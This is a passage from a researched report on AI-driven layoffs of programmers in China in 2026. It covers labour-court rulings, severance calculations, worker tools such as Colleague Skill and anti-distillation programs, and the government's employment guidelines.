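| Yantai | Kang, cashier in a finance department, hired in 2015 | November 2026 | 78,000 yuan on top of severance already paid |

Reuters' count of at least three rulings was therefore correct in June, and the Yantai case has since added another. None of the four workers was a programmer, though Zhou's job was the closest to programming. He matched users' questions with language models and filtered out illegal or private material until the models could do this, according to eHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026).

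The amount for Liu comes from a weak source, Leodex's *Beijing rules AI automation cannot justify mass layoffs, orders compensation*, but it is plausible. Liu had worked for the company for about fifteen and a half years, so double severance of that size would imply a salary of roughly 25,500 yuan a month.

### Why adopting AI counted as the firm's own choice

Liu's company collected map data by hand until early 2024, when it switched to automated collection and closed his department. It dismissed him late that year. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), an international law firm, the arbitrators applied a Beijing guideline on what counts as a major change in circumstances. The guideline requires a change that neither side could have foreseen when they made the contract and that makes its main terms impossible or grossly unfair to carry out. Beijing Daily's *员工因岗位被AI替代遭解雇* (2025) lists examples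 such as natural disasters and changes in law or policy that force a company to move or stop production.

Buying an AI system is different because managers decide whether and when to do it. The arbitrators accepted that Liu's company was responding to competition, but considered that an ordinary business risk. By dismissing Liu, the company had passed the risk to him while keeping the benefit of the new technology.

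A company could reply that it has little choice once all its rivals use AI. The Guangzhou court left some room for that argument. Its judge, Chen Shiyuan, said that one "cannot generalise" about AI replacement, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *“岗位被AI取代”不是违法解雇的挡箭牌！* (2026). She thought courts should ask whether the way AI took over a particular job in a particular industry was irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's reasonable control.

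That would be hard to show for a programmer. A company that hired a front-end engineer in 2025 could hardly claim it did not know that AI might write web pages. Liu's employer lost even though he had joined in 2009, and the argument should be stronger for people hired that long ago.

Employers also had trouble proving that the work no longer existed. Wei's company abolished the post of graphic designer but created one for designers who handle whole projects, so it still needed people who could design. In the Yantai case, Kang's company submitted contracts and resolutions about its new finance system. The court found that these showed how management had reached its decision, but not that the system had made it impossible to keep Kang's job. Shuimu's *借口岗位被智能系统替代辞退员工* (2026), a report on a Yantai news site, explains that other people in the finance department were still at work.

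The same reasoning could help front-end engineers, because a company that merges front-end and back-end work still needs somebody to build its pages. Zhao Shu's employer in Shanghai, where back-end engineers had taken over her work, might have to explain why it didn't offer to train her as a full-stack engineer. No court has tested this argument in a published ruling.

### What an employer has to offer first

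Even when circumstances have genuinely changed, Article 40(3) requires a company to try to agree on a different contract with an employee before dismissing them. All four employers did this badly or not at all.

Zhou's company came closest, offering him an ordinary operations job at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000. The Hangzhou court held that a 40 per cent pay cut was not a reasonable offer, Wang (2026) reported in *Chinese courts rule AI-driven layoffs and pay cuts illegal*. The courts did not say in any of the rulings how large a cut would be acceptable.

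Wei's company talked to him about severance but apparently not about another job. It told the court that it had verbally offered him the new design post, but it had no evidence of this. Wei said he would have accepted. China Youth Daily's *公司以“AI替岗”为由裁员* (2026) adds that the company never trained him to design with AI between introducing the tool and dismissing him.

In Yantai, an assessment form showed that the company had judged Kang unsuitable for its vacancies before the talks began. During the talks, the company said it would not pursue a transfer. The court concluded that the company had been negotiating Kang's departure, not a new contract. The company's own union had objected in writing, which also counted against the company. Before dismissing a worker without their agreement, employers must tell the union their reasons and consider its reply, but the union can't veto the decision.

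To be legally safe, an employer should offer the worker a specific job at similar pay, with training if necessary, and keep a written record of the offer. Caixin Global's *Chinese courts rule companies cannot fire workers simply to replace them* (2026) reports similar advice from the Hangzhou court. Offering such a job is easier for a growing company than for one cutting posts everywhere.

### What it costs to dismiss an engineer

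Ordinary severance is one month's pay for each year of service. A final part-year of six months or more counts as a full year, and a shorter one earns half a month's pay. The monthly figure is the worker's average over the previous 12 months. If *N* is the number of years and *W* the monthly wage:

ordinary severance = *N* × *W*

severance plus a month's pay in place of notice = (*N* + 1) × *W*

compensation for unlawful dismissal = 2 × *N* × *W*

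If someone earns more than three times the local average wage, the calculation uses three times the average instead and counts no more than 12 years of work. The table adds a highly paid engineer to show the effect, assuming a local average of 12,000 yuan a month and therefore a wage cap of 36,000.

| Engineer | Ordinary severance | With a month's pay in place of notice | Unlawful dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
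| 25,000 yuan a month, 1 year | 25,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 25,000 yuan a month, 10 years | 250,000 | 275,000 | 500,000 |
| 60,000 yuan a month, 10 years | 360,000 | 420,000 | 720,000 |

The engineer with one year's service is in much the same position as Lin Yue at Ctrip. If his employer gives no notice, a lawful dismissal costs 50,000 yuan (about $7,000), the same as an unlawful one, so the threat of double pay hardly protects him. For the engineer with ten years' service, an unlawful dismissal costs 225,000 yuan more than a lawful one, which gives the employer a good reason to follow the correct procedure or offer a generous settlement.

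This supports 36Kr's explanation of why juniors were an obvious choice for dismissal. If a company gives a month's pay in place of notice, it recovers the cost of dismissing the junior after two months without his salary, and the cost of dismissing the ten-year veteran on the same wage after 11 months.

The highly paid engineer costs the most to dismiss, but the company recovers the money in seven months because the cap keeps his severance low relative to his salary. Without the cap, his ordinary severance would be 600,000 yuan. A manager who has to cut the wage bill, like those at Xiaomi, may find a highly paid veteran a better target than one on average pay.

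The cap can leave a better-paid worker with less money. With 15 years' service, an engineer on 35,000 yuan a month would get 525,000 yuan in ordinary severance. A colleague with the same service on 37,000 yuan would be over the 36,000-yuan threshold and get 12 times that amount, or 432,000 yuan.

Zhou's award seems larger than these rules would produce. He had worked for his company for a little over two years, so double severance on 25,000 yuan a month would be about 125,000 yuan, less than half of what the court gave him. His average pay may have been higher once bonuses were included, or the award may have covered something else. eHangzhou reports that the company had offered him 311,695 yuan. If that offer and the award cover the same claims, the court gave him less than he had turned down. The published accounts don't explain the difference.

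### Leaving by agreement or when a contract ends

Article 36 lets an employer and a worker end a contract at any time if both agree. The employer needs no grounds and does not have to mention AI. If the employer proposed ending the contract, it still owes ordinary severance.

Paying a programmer to sign a termination agreement is probably the easiest way to dismiss him because of AI. If the company offers the engineer with one year of service 50,000 yuan, he has little reason to refuse, because he could get no more than that under the double-pay rule. The engineer with ten years can hold out for more than 275,000, since a court might award him 500,000. A worker who is unlawfully dismissed can also ask for his job back, and the employer must reinstate him unless that has become impossible, though all four published cases ended in payment instead.

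A company can also let a worker's fixed-term contract expire. It doesn't need a reason or have to give 30 days' notice, but it owes severance unless the worker has turned down a renewal on the same or better terms. Li Hao, the Meituan engineer whose contract was due to end in July, expected to leave this way.

The law limits how often a company can do this. After ten years' service or two fixed-term contracts in a row, a worker can normally insist on an open-ended contract like Kang's, which has no expiry date. A company can therefore drop someone most easily when their first contract ends, which again puts newer employees at a disadvantage.

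### Contractors

These rules rarely stop a tech company from dropping its contractors, since it isn't their legal employer. The law requires staffing agencies to give their workers contracts of at least two years and to keep paying them between assignments, but that pay can be as low as the local minimum wage. A contract programmer could therefore remain officially employed but lose most of his income as soon as the client no longer needs him.

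The law also restricts agency workers to temporary, supporting or substitute posts, and a temporary post can last no more than six months. Those limits should make it difficult to staff a core programming team with agency workers for years, but a tech company can pay an outside firm to deliver a whole project using that firm's employees. The programmers then have to bring any claim against the outside firm, even if they lost their work because the tech company decided to use AI.

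### Going to court

In Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026), Guang Li, a specialist in Chinese employment law at Taylor Wessing, says that China's laws in some respects protect workers more than those of Germany or the United States. Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour at Cornell University, told the broadcaster that the Chinese state has neither the capacity nor the interest to enforce its laws rigorously. Much therefore depends on whether individual workers are willing to sue.

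Contesting a dismissal takes time. Zhou lost his job in January 2025, and the Hangzhou court published its ruling in his favor 15 months later. His lawyer, Jiang Xiaotong, said in The Star's *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026) that he was 35 and had family and financial pressures. Wei went through arbitration and two courts for 35,000 yuan, or about $5,200. Someone in his position might reasonably take the first offer and spend the time looking for work.

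Jiang said the ruling had made people much more willing to go to court. A white paper from the Hangzhou court, which China Youth Daily cited in June, found that labour cases involving AI and other new technologies had already risen markedly in 2025.

The published rulings give these workers a strong argument but no guarantee. Chinese courts are not bound by precedent in the way English and American courts are. The Hangzhou court issued Zhou's case as a "typical" example, which other judges can use as a model. Even the ten overtime cases that the Supreme People's Court published in 2021 were not binding, and Zhou's came from a city court. The Beijing guideline applies only in Beijing. Yu told Workers' Daily that it remains uncertain how courts will apply Articles 40 and 41 to AI, because neither was written with AI in mind.

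The four victories also don't show how often workers win, because courts and labour bureaus choose which cases to publicise and have been using these to warn employers. Workers who lost, or who settled before a hearing, wouldn't be among them. Wei himself lost at the first stage, when the arbitration panel found that his company had done nothing unlawful.

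## How have workers responded?

Most programmers have responded to the threat from AI individually. Many learned to use coding agents and tried to join AI projects. Others left the big internet companies or tried to start businesses, though those businesses seldom earned them a living. In the spring of 2026, a few built tools to stop employers from copying what they know. Workers in other occupations have led the public protests against AI.

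### Moving towards AI work

He Chuan, the Alibaba engineer who expects his coding agent to hasten the end of his own job, has practical reasons to keep building it. His team calls its ordinary products the "old city" and its AI work the "new city". He told 晚点LatePost that a result in the new city could bring him a better rating within a year, and he puts his chances at about 50%. If Alibaba dismisses him, he can expect a large severance payment. If he resigned, he would get neither, and he worries that no other employer would match his pay.

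Liu Hao, the back-end engineer whose company had sidelined him, devoted himself to working with AI. In the month after the Lunar New Year he gave his agent more than 600 tasks in over 20 areas of work, according to Sun, and found he could deliver a two-week request in two days.

Gao Hong benefited more from the change, although her year of work on agents didn't save her job at Shopee. When she applied to ByteDance for front-end jobs a few years earlier, interviewers often asked technical questions she couldn't answer. Applying as an agent engineer in 2026, she often found she knew more than the interviewer. Start-ups building agents for games and finance described their problems to her and asked how she would design the process and where it might go wrong. Such experience doesn't guarantee a quick offer, though, as Chen Cheng's job search showed.

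### Colleague Skill and the tools against it

Colleague Skill is a free program that turns a person's work records into a Skill for an AI agent. Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old engineer at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote it on a whim in under four hours, Jiang reported in the South China Morning Post article *Colleague Skill*. Zhou said he wanted to spare people repetitive work. On GitHub, he imagined a colleague who quits and leaves behind "a mountain of unmaintained docs", and jokingly offered that colleague "cyber-immortality". Young workers who were already worried about their jobs shared the project as a meme.

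*COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains how the program works. The user enters a name and a short profile, then supplies the colleague's records, such as emails, documents, screenshots and messages from the workplace chat services Feishu and DingTalk. A language model analyses these records to identify how the person works (including their procedures, technical standards and lessons from past mistakes) and how they write and deal with other people. The program puts each set of findings in a text file that anyone can edit, then combines the two into a Skill that agents such as Claude Code and OpenClaw can load.

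For an engineer who reviews code, the Skill might tell an agent to check first whether the code confirms who the user is and whether it could leak private data, and to leave smaller faults until later. If the copy gets something wrong, the user can type a correction such as "he would not say that". The program records the situation, the wrong response and the right one, and saves a new version.

Zhou and colleagues present their examples as illustrations of the design and don't claim that the result reproduces a person. Some users were making Skills of Steve Jobs and the Buddha. About 18,500 GitHub users had starred the project by 28 May, which indicates interest but doesn't show that companies were replacing people with the program.

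Within a week of the program going viral, a developer called kokimemo released a tool to defeat this kind of copying. Turning a person's knowledge into a Skill in this way is usually called "distilling". In *Anti-distill Skill*, kokimemo objects that large technology firms make employees write down years of experience and then treat it as company property.

An employee who has to submit a Skill first runs the file through the anti-distillation tool. The tool rates how easily the company could use each section to replace the employee, then swaps the valuable parts for professional language that is correct but useless. It produces a cleaned version for the company and a private backup of the original. The employee can leave about 80, 60 or 40 per cent of the core knowledge in the company's copy. kokimemo recommends 80 per cent where managers read submissions carefully, and 40 per cent where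 they only check that a file has arrived.

Suppose a programmer writes that an agent must not retry a failed payment until the bank's nightly file arrives, because retrying earlier charges the customer twice. The cleaned version might tell the agent to handle failed payments promptly and keep the data consistent. A manager could read that without noticing anything missing, but might find out quickly by running the Skill on a real payment.

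The percentages are settings, and kokimemo reports no test of how much a company could still learn from the cleaned file. The tool also protects only what the employee writes in that file. Colleague Skill can work from old messages and documents that an employer may already have.

Caixin Global (2026) reports that the anti-distillation tool attracted over four million views. It also describes a milder tool, "keep-a-hand.skill", which helps workers hand over their standard procedures while withholding the skills that are hardest to replace, such as critical judgment.

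None of this helps someone whose employer already has a usable copy. Li Yao, a former video editor, discovered after she resigned that her old company was using an AI clone of her voice in advertisements without her consent. She spends her evenings scrolling through videos to find and report the ads, but new ones soon replace those that are taken down. Suing would be slow and expensive because it is very hard to prove that a company trained a model on a particular employee's data.

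### Older industries, state jobs and video-making

Qiu Yuewen, the headhunter, told Jiemian that his firm increasingly places programmers from big internet companies in medicine, retail, consumer goods and manufacturing. These companies want AI agents but have few people who can build them, so they may put a newcomer in charge of the work. Total pay is lower, but Qiu says hourly pay is about the same because the hours are shorter.

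Age matters less there too. Qiu said such employers would take people of 40, and up to 45 for senior posts, partly because many drug researchers have doctorates and are older. He thinks the move can add five to ten years to a career. He earns his living from these placements, so he has a reason to describe them favourably, and he does not say how many people have made the move.

A state job offers more security. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* (2026) describes posts in the official civil-service quota as almost impossible to lose, and cites estimates that around 50 million people are on some kind of government-funded payroll. But tight public finances have reduced hiring and led the state to outsource more of its work. Some of the programmers LatePost interviewed had already moved to state-owned or foreign companies.

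Manual trades are harder to assess. Time Weekly says laid-off programmers running street stalls have become a popular topic online, but it names no programmer who runs one. Fei Zhaojun, the 40-year-old programmer who lost his job in Beijing, now makes short videos about ordinary people's lives while he decides what to do next. He told Chan and Fu that the videos don't earn him a living.

### How often does a one-person company pay?

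In a one-person company, often called an OPC in China, a founder uses AI for work that would normally need a team, from building the product to finding customers. Yao Jianhua, a professor at Fudan University, says in *“一人公司”如何行稳致远* (Oriental Outlook magazine, 2026) that these companies can have up to five employees in Hainan, fewer than ten in Shanghai and Suzhou, and up to 20 in Hangzhou and Wuhan. He says new registrations rose by 47 per cent in the first half of 2025, before most of the layoffs described here.

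Dingjiao One's report *跟风“一人公司”：忙了半年，0收入* (2026), whose title describes half a year's work for no income, follows five people who tried running one-person companies. Four of them appear in the table. The other two founders in the table come from favourable articles in the Hangzhou press, *第一批OPC创业者怎么样了？* (郑, 2026) and *被AI淘汰后，湖南小伙靠AI在杭州开了一家“一人公司” 月入数万元* (邵, 谭 and colleagues, 2026).

| Founder | Previous work | Result by summer 2026 |
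|---|---|---|
| Gao Laozhuang, 31, Chengdu | software architect at a large tech firm | two products, no users, no income |
| Chen Hao, Hangzhou | product manager | four products, no users |
| Programmer in Shenzhen | ten years at large tech firms | two failed attempts; back in a job |
| Cheng Laolang | corporate trainer | about 20,000 yuan a month |
| Peng Qingyun, 35, Hangzhou | brand designer | tens of thousands of yuan a month |
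| Shi Hong, Hangzhou | technical manager at a large tech firm | seven people; expects revenue of over 5 million yuan this year |

Cheng has come across 50 or 60 of these AI businesses. He estimates that about 20 per cent support their owner and fewer than 10 per cent pay as well as a job. Seven or eight of the other founders were preparing to go back to employment. Cheng is describing people he knows, most of them with new businesses, so a proper survey might give a different rate. Dingjiao One's reporters also found that many published success stories inflate the founder's income, and that some founders actually make their money selling courses.

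AI rarely held these founders back. Gao Laozhuang pays only 150 yuan a month for ChatGPT, which quickly builds simple web pages for him. But he has no salary and works nine or ten hours a day, six days a week. At the upper end, that equals a 996 schedule, which is 60 hours a week excluding breaks. A 100,000-yuan consulting job fell through for the Shenzhen programmer, and customers on another project disputed the work or paid late. Cheng thinks most founders who fail believe too much in their product and know too little about who would pay for it.

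Shi had advantages that many laid-off programmers lack. He had managed technical staff for over ten years, left by choice at the end of 2023, and found his first customer, a listed company, within a kilometre of his office. His firm builds "digital employees", agents that take over tasks such as replanning a factory project when the order changes. Five million yuan shared among seven people is about 714,000 each before the firm pays for tokens and other costs, slightly less than the 720,000 a year that an engineer on 60,000 a month earns.

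Peng lost his job in 2023 and sent out several hundred applications, but got almost no replies. He now makes short AI dramas for foreign audiences, and he bases his monthly income figure on completing two of them.

He also has help from a Hangzhou district that supplies founders with AI accounts and offices. The site where he works had admitted 63 businesses from more than 1,600 applications, so its tenants are not typical. One of his neighbours, Wang Wei, was greatly relieved to receive 600 million free tokens for a tool that analyses investments. The Alibaba engineer who topped his department's token ranking used almost that many in a day.

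Trying out a business is less risky for someone who still has a salary. Zhou Ziyou still works as a senior developer at a large firm abroad while he runs his two-person company.

### Mortgages, children and savings

An engineer with a family has less time to experiment. A mortgage of 21,000 yuan a month, like the one Wu of ByteDance left, would use up the 50,000-yuan payoff of an engineer with one year's service in less than two and a half months. An engineer who earned 60,000 yuan a month and had worked for ten years might leave with 420,000 yuan, enough for 20 months of the mortgage if the household had no other expenses.

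Taking a job with shorter hours at the same hourly rate can also strain a budget. If pay fell from 60,000 to 40,000 yuan, the same mortgage would rise from 35 per cent of the salary to more than half. Selling the flat may not solve the problem, because a long housing slump has reduced many families' wealth. Chan and Fu report that people afraid of losing their jobs have become reluctant to spend.

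Chinese households spend 17.1 per cent of their income on education, which ChinaTalk calls the highest share in the world. If two parents earn equal salaries and one loses their job, the same school and tutoring bills take 34 per cent of the remaining income.

Employers in China also typically pay the equivalent of 16 per cent of a worker's wages into a pension, 6 per cent into medical insurance and 5 to 12 per cent into a housing fund. Workers may not notice these contributions until they stop, and a founder has to replace them or do without. Chen Hao, who took a redundancy payment to start his business, at one point had 986 yuan in his account, and used earlier savings to fill the gap in his social insurance.

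Some programmers who still have jobs are preparing for this. They told Jiemian that they were cutting unnecessary spending and investments to have cash available.

### Anxious about work, less hostile to AI

By June, posts on the social media app RedNote with the hashtag "AI anxiety" had drawn over 7.8 million views. Users argued about whether AI would make them obsolete, like the European weavers who lost their work to power looms, according to the Reuters report in The Manila Times. Zhu Jiang, the engineer at a foreign company, calmly makes a similar comparison. He chose computing by accident when civil engineering was the fashionable degree, and feels that one such stroke of luck is enough for anyone.

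Surveys had found widespread worry before the 2026 layoffs. Tencent's research institute surveyed more than 3,000 Chinese internet users in September 2025, and nearly 80 per cent feared that AI would devalue their professional skills. Younger people were more anxious about their careers. The *People's Daily* reported the same year that 71.59 per cent of young respondents were concerned about "high-quality employment and the impact of AI technology". That answer combines two concerns, so it doesn't show how many respondents were worried mainly about AI.

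Even so, He Shujing, the analyst at Plenum, told Chan and Fu that there seems to be "far less anti-AI sentiment" in China than elsewhere. She finds most people positive, neutral or mildly interested. She says those who fear replacement or have already left their jobs are often keen to try starting a business using AI. This is her impression, and the two surveys can't be used to check the comparison with other countries because they covered only people in China.

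Workers who fear for their jobs can also be enthusiastic about AI. Selena Guo of the advisory firm China Policy told ChinaTalk that white-collar workers worry about being replaced by someone who knows how to use OpenClaw. That worry gives them more reason to install OpenClaw than to campaign against it.

ChinaTalk's interviewees also pointed to pride, encouraged by propaganda, in Chinese AI companies such as DeepSeek, and to the visible benefits of earlier technology, such as broadband in poor villages. ChinaTalk's own rough estimate is that 72 per cent of Chinese workers have jobs that require them to be physically present, compared with 47 per cent in the United States. A smaller share of Chinese workers therefore has an immediate reason to fear software, though programmers do.

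### Why protest is rare

Chinese workers cannot legally form a union outside the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, which is part of the Communist Party's apparatus and has roughly 300 million members. Its company branches often act more like a personnel department than a workers' representative. When workers in Shenzhen tried to organise independently in 2018, the government cracked down and jailed some of those involved.

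Cornell sociologist Eli Friedman told ChinaTalk that many union officials do their best at an impossible job, because the state tells them to represent workers but forbids them to confront management or lead a strike. They can occasionally be useful. In Kang's case in Yantai, the company union objected to one dismissal, but it did not bargain over how many jobs the company could automate.

Companies often made the 2026 cuts quietly and one person at a time, which must also have discouraged protest. A worker who has been offered severance risks losing it by protesting. Programmers organised online against long hours in 2019 through the 996.ICU page, but staff at the companies it named were still working together.

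Workers in other fields have protested more openly. Drivers who feared losing their work to driverless cars held scattered protests or similar actions. In March 2026, several well-known voice actors publicly objected to companies using their voices without permission to train AI and sell synthetic speech. Chinese performers have no industry-wide union contract like that of Hollywood actors, so they depend on public complaints, state media coverage and the courts.

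A voice actor can play a recording and let the public recognise the voice. The Beijing Internet Court ruled in 2024 that using a recognisable voice for AI speech without specific consent can violate a person's rights. A front-end engineer whose former colleagues now use an agent to produce her pages has nothing as recognisable to show, even if the agent follows instructions she wrote.

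## What have commentators and the government said?

By December 2026 the Chinese government had a national policy on jobs lost to AI, but most of it encouraged rather than required companies to protect workers. Officials want firms to adopt AI quickly but also want to avoid mass unemployment. Chinese experts disagree mostly about who should bear the losses when these aims conflict.

### What the 70 and 90 per cent targets count

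AI Plus is the government's programme for spreading AI through the economy. In *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), the State Council set a target for the "penetration rate" of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

The 70 per cent target counts the use of devices and agents, not the jobs or tasks that AI has taken over. News reports often describe it as 70 per cent AI adoption in key industries, as the Reuters report in The Manila Times and IANS did. The sentence that sets the target doesn't specify whether the percentage is of people, companies or machines, and the Chinese original adds "and other applications", which leaves the list open. An office where everybody has an AI laptop might therefore count in full even if nobody's work has changed, and replacing half a company's programmers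 with one agent might hardly affect the figure.

Statistics on how far AI has already spread are just as hard to compare. On 12 October 2026, the state news agency Xinhua put the adoption rate in key industries above 80 per cent in *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026). Eleven days later, Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) reported that just over 30 per cent of larger manufacturers had adopted AI by the end of 2025. According to Chan and Fu, the market research firm IDC found that 47.5 per cent of industrial companies said they used AI models and agents in 2025, up from 9.6 per cent a year earlier. These figures can't all measure the same thing, so they can't show how close China is to its target.

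Local governments have added to the pressure. Chongqing's AI Plus plan (2025) aims for 70 per cent in 2026, a year ahead of the national target, and 80 per cent in 2027.

### Jobs for 12.7 million graduates

The other aim is stable employment. In its five-year employment plan, *实施就业优先战略“十五五”规划* (2026), the State Council made avoiding large-scale unemployment its "bottom line".

The overall figures look calm. Urban unemployment was 5.1 per cent in October 2026, and the government's target for the year was around 5.5 per cent, according to Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026). Young people are doing much worse. 钛媒体's *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026) gives the October rates by age:

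| Age | Unemployment rate, October 2026 |
|---|---|
| 16 to 24 | 17.2% |
| 25 to 29 | 7.3% |
| 30 to 59 | 3.9% |

The unemployment rates by age exclude students. The youngest group's rate was 18.9 per cent in August, just after a record 12.7 million students graduated from university in 2026. In 中新网's *国家统计局公布9月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026), an official at the statistics bureau attributed the summer rise to graduation season and the later fall to graduates finding work.

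Neither the high youth unemployment rate nor the low rate for older workers is a good guide to unemployment among programmers. Most of those who lost their jobs in their thirties or forties belong to the group whose rate has stayed at 3.9 per cent for four months. Even if all of IANS's 130,000 job losses had been real layoffs, they would equal only about 1 per cent of the 12 million urban jobs the government wanted to create that year, so a crisis among programmers could easily leave the national rate unchanged.

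### From reassurance to a national policy

Reuters reported in June that state media were assuring workers that AI was not "stealing people's rice bowls", meaning their livelihoods. Officials were studying AI's effect on jobs but had not issued a detailed response. Further comment followed over the next few months.

| Date in 2026 | Issued by | What it contained on AI and jobs |
|---|---|---|
| March | Central government | a promise in the annual work report to help employment adapt to AI |
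| June | State Council | the five-year employment plan, with AI and jobs as a key task |
| July | Central government | a target of helping 25 million unemployed urban workers into new jobs by 2030 |
| September | Industry ministry | a plan for AI in the software industry |
| September | Jiangsu province | trials of limits on automation and a survey of AI's effect on jobs |
| 10 October | Human resources ministry | an announcement that a national initiative was coming |
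| 23 October | General Office of the State Council | guidelines with 18 tasks |

The early documents were mostly about creating jobs. The June plan called for more start-ups that use AI and new kinds of work that combine people with AI, according to Global Times' *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks* (2026). The July target covers everyone who loses a job in a city, not just people replaced by AI.

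The September software plan matters most to programmers. It aims to have 20,000 of the larger software companies using AI coding tools by 2028, 第一财经 reported in *促进软件产业就业友好发展，工信部发布AI+软件实施方案* (2026). It also promises "employment-friendly" development, including retraining and an assessment of AI's effect on software jobs. However, 第一财经 lists no numerical targets for jobs saved or people retrained. If the ministry has to show results by 2028, it will find adoption of the tools easier to measure than job protection.

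Lyu Weifeng, the secretary-general of the China Software Industry Association, said at the ministry's press conference that new jobs would not replace old ones one for one. For a while, he said, the industry might have too few people with mixed skills and too little work for those who do routine coding. Xinhua's *担忧AI替代程序员 这份实施方案有回应* (2026) presented the plan as an answer to fears that AI would replace programmers.

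### What the October guidelines ask of companies

第一财经's *国办：拓展新兴领域人工智能就业新空间* (2026) reproduces the guidelines in full. The General Office tells local governments to offer affected workers career advice, training, job referrals and help starting a business, and to pay unemployment benefits in full and on time. It also orders a special survey of AI's effect on employment and adds AI to the government's emergency planning for mass unemployment.

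The main new idea for employers is an "unemployment buffer period". A company that introduces AI on a large scale would warn affected workers in advance and help them move to other work. The General Office only encourages companies to try this. Beijing News pointed out in *国务院部署应对AI替岗，劳动者转型能获得什么政策支持？* (2026) that it set no length for the period and no rate of pay.

The newspaper's example is a Ms Guo from Guangdong, who translated and checked subtitles for short dramas sold abroad. She first corrected the AI's translations, and then her company gave the whole job to AI. She negotiated a month of continued work while she looked for something else.

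A longer buffer would be expensive for an employer. Keeping on an engineer who earns 25,000 yuan a month for three months would cost 75,000 yuan in wages, while dismissing him unlawfully after one year costs 50,000. The company would get three months' work, but that work may not be worth much if AI has already taken over most of his tasks. Few companies are likely to offer junior staff such a buffer voluntarily.

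Under the guidelines, officials should also be careful about the scope and speed of AI adoption in labour-intensive industries, and favour its use where work is dangerous or workers are scarce. This probably won't help programmers, because Chinese officials usually use "labour-intensive" to mean industries such as clothing and electronics assembly, and the industry ministry is trying to speed up AI coding.

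Officials must now assess the risk to jobs when they review certain AI projects that could cause heavy job losses. The General Office did not list the industries covered or set a threshold for "heavy". Tiantai, a county in Zhejiang province, had already assessed 13 big investments in a similar way by November 2025. It postponed one, an operating platform for a virtual power plant, partly because it would support too few local jobs. But a county has little reason to worry about jobs that a project destroys elsewhere. And officials probably have no project to review when a company like Meituan gives its own engineers a coding agent.

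Jiangsu's September measures include exploring a stricter rule that would require a minimum share of human work in labour-intensive industries. The province has not announced a figure.

### Will new jobs appear in time?

Wang Song, who teaches economics at the Communist Party's Central Party School, thinks the damage will be temporary, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026). He compares it to "Engels' pause", a period in early industrial Britain when output grew for decades while wages barely rose. He blames the way people organised production around the machines rather than the machines themselves, so he thinks sharing the gains more widely should shorten the pause.

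Officials often point to new occupations as a reason for optimism. China added 72 to its official list in five years, including AI trainer, and announced another 11 in 2026. But adding an occupation to the list doesn't show how many people work in it.

The software industry's record is better evidence for the optimists. Its revenue reached 15.48 trillion yuan in 2025, after growing by an average of 15.1 per cent a year since 2012. At that rate it would double in about five years, and each programmer could bring in twice as much revenue without any job losses. But AI makes software cheaper, and if prices halve, the industry has to sell four times as much to double its revenue.

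In *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业* (2025), Cai Fang, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, warns that AI may create fewer jobs than it destroys, and that the new jobs may come later than the losses. There is also evidence that growth in advanced industries doesn't help employment much. 张 (2026), in *10月失业率降到5.1%，就业大局稳住了*, cites economic models in which high-tech industries support noticeably fewer jobs than property or services do. Eswar Prasad, an economist at Cornell University, likewise told Chan and Fu that China's tech industries may be productive without creating many jobs.

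Some experts think China will eventually need the automation anyway because its population is ageing. Xuenan Cao of San Francisco Bay University says that by 2050 the country should have fewer than two people of working age for every pensioner. Lou Lingtong, who runs a robot company in Zhejiang, told Beijing News that clothing factories already struggle to replace workers who retire or leave. Robots that fill those vacancies don't put anyone out of work, but programming has no similar shortage of workers in 2026, when experienced engineers are sending out dozens of applications.

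### Slowing AI down, or taxing it

Cai wants laws and policies to steer AI developers away from making worker replacement a goal, since employing fewer people is only one way to raise productivity. He doesn't want to stop AI itself. At the 2026 Bund Summit, he also called for more investment in services where productivity is low and demand would grow strongly if they became cheaper or better. Elderly care might be one example. Such work could keep employment up, although a programmer who moved into it would probably take a large pay cut.

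Wei Qijia, a researcher at a government economic institute, proposed regulating "unnecessary" replacement that brings society no matching benefit. Wei seems to have in mind cases such as a company that dismisses its testers, lets AI check the code and then releases more faulty software, saving money while its customers deal with the faults. An official would have trouble identifying such a case from outside the company, especially before it happened.

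The usual objection to slowing AI down is that a country that does so will fall behind. *AI时代稳就业要做好两个“加法”* (袁, 2026), a commentary in Science and Technology Daily, says the October guidelines aim to help workers react earlier, not to slow the technology. That description fits programming, but it isn't quite right overall, because the General Office asks for caution about the pace of adoption in labour-intensive industries.

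A tax would let companies decide which uses of AI are worth the cost, but it would have to be very high to save many programmers' jobs. If 8,000 yuan of tokens a month could replace an engineer who earns 25,000, the tax would have to exceed 200 per cent to make the engineer cheaper. A lower tax could still raise money for retraining, but it would also fall on companies that use AI to help their staff instead of replacing them.

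The case for changing how China taxes employment is stronger. Employers pay social contributions of 27 to 34 per cent on top of a worker's wages, and nothing comparable for an AI agent. On a monthly wage of 25,000 yuan, the contributions come to 6,750 to 8,500 yuan, about as much as the tokens cost. Cutting them would make people cheaper to employ, but the government would have to find the money for pensions elsewhere. The October guidelines include neither a tax on AI nor a cut in contributions.

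### Retraining before dismissal

Yang Fuwei, a law professor at Southwest University, told Beijing News that companies changing their business should look after workers through negotiation, transfers and training, and must not use transfers to force anyone to resign. Liang Zheng, who studies AI governance at Tsinghua University, thinks retraining should start when a company introduces AI, so that as many people as possible can stay.

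JD.com has an example of retraining that worked. Yuchen, a customer service agent there, feared that a chatbot would replace him. He became an AI trainer, using his almost ten years of experience with customers to correct the chatbot's answers. JD.com says its customer service division has moved several thousand people into new or upgraded roles over two years. It doesn't say how many others left, so the figure can't show how often retraining succeeds.

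The argument for retraining is strongest for workers whose old experience is useful in the new job, such as Yuchen or a front-end engineer who learns back-end work. But retraining can't save a job if the company wants fewer engineers of every kind. A course in full-stack development would not have saved the jobs in Cang Shu's group when Meituan nearly emptied it.

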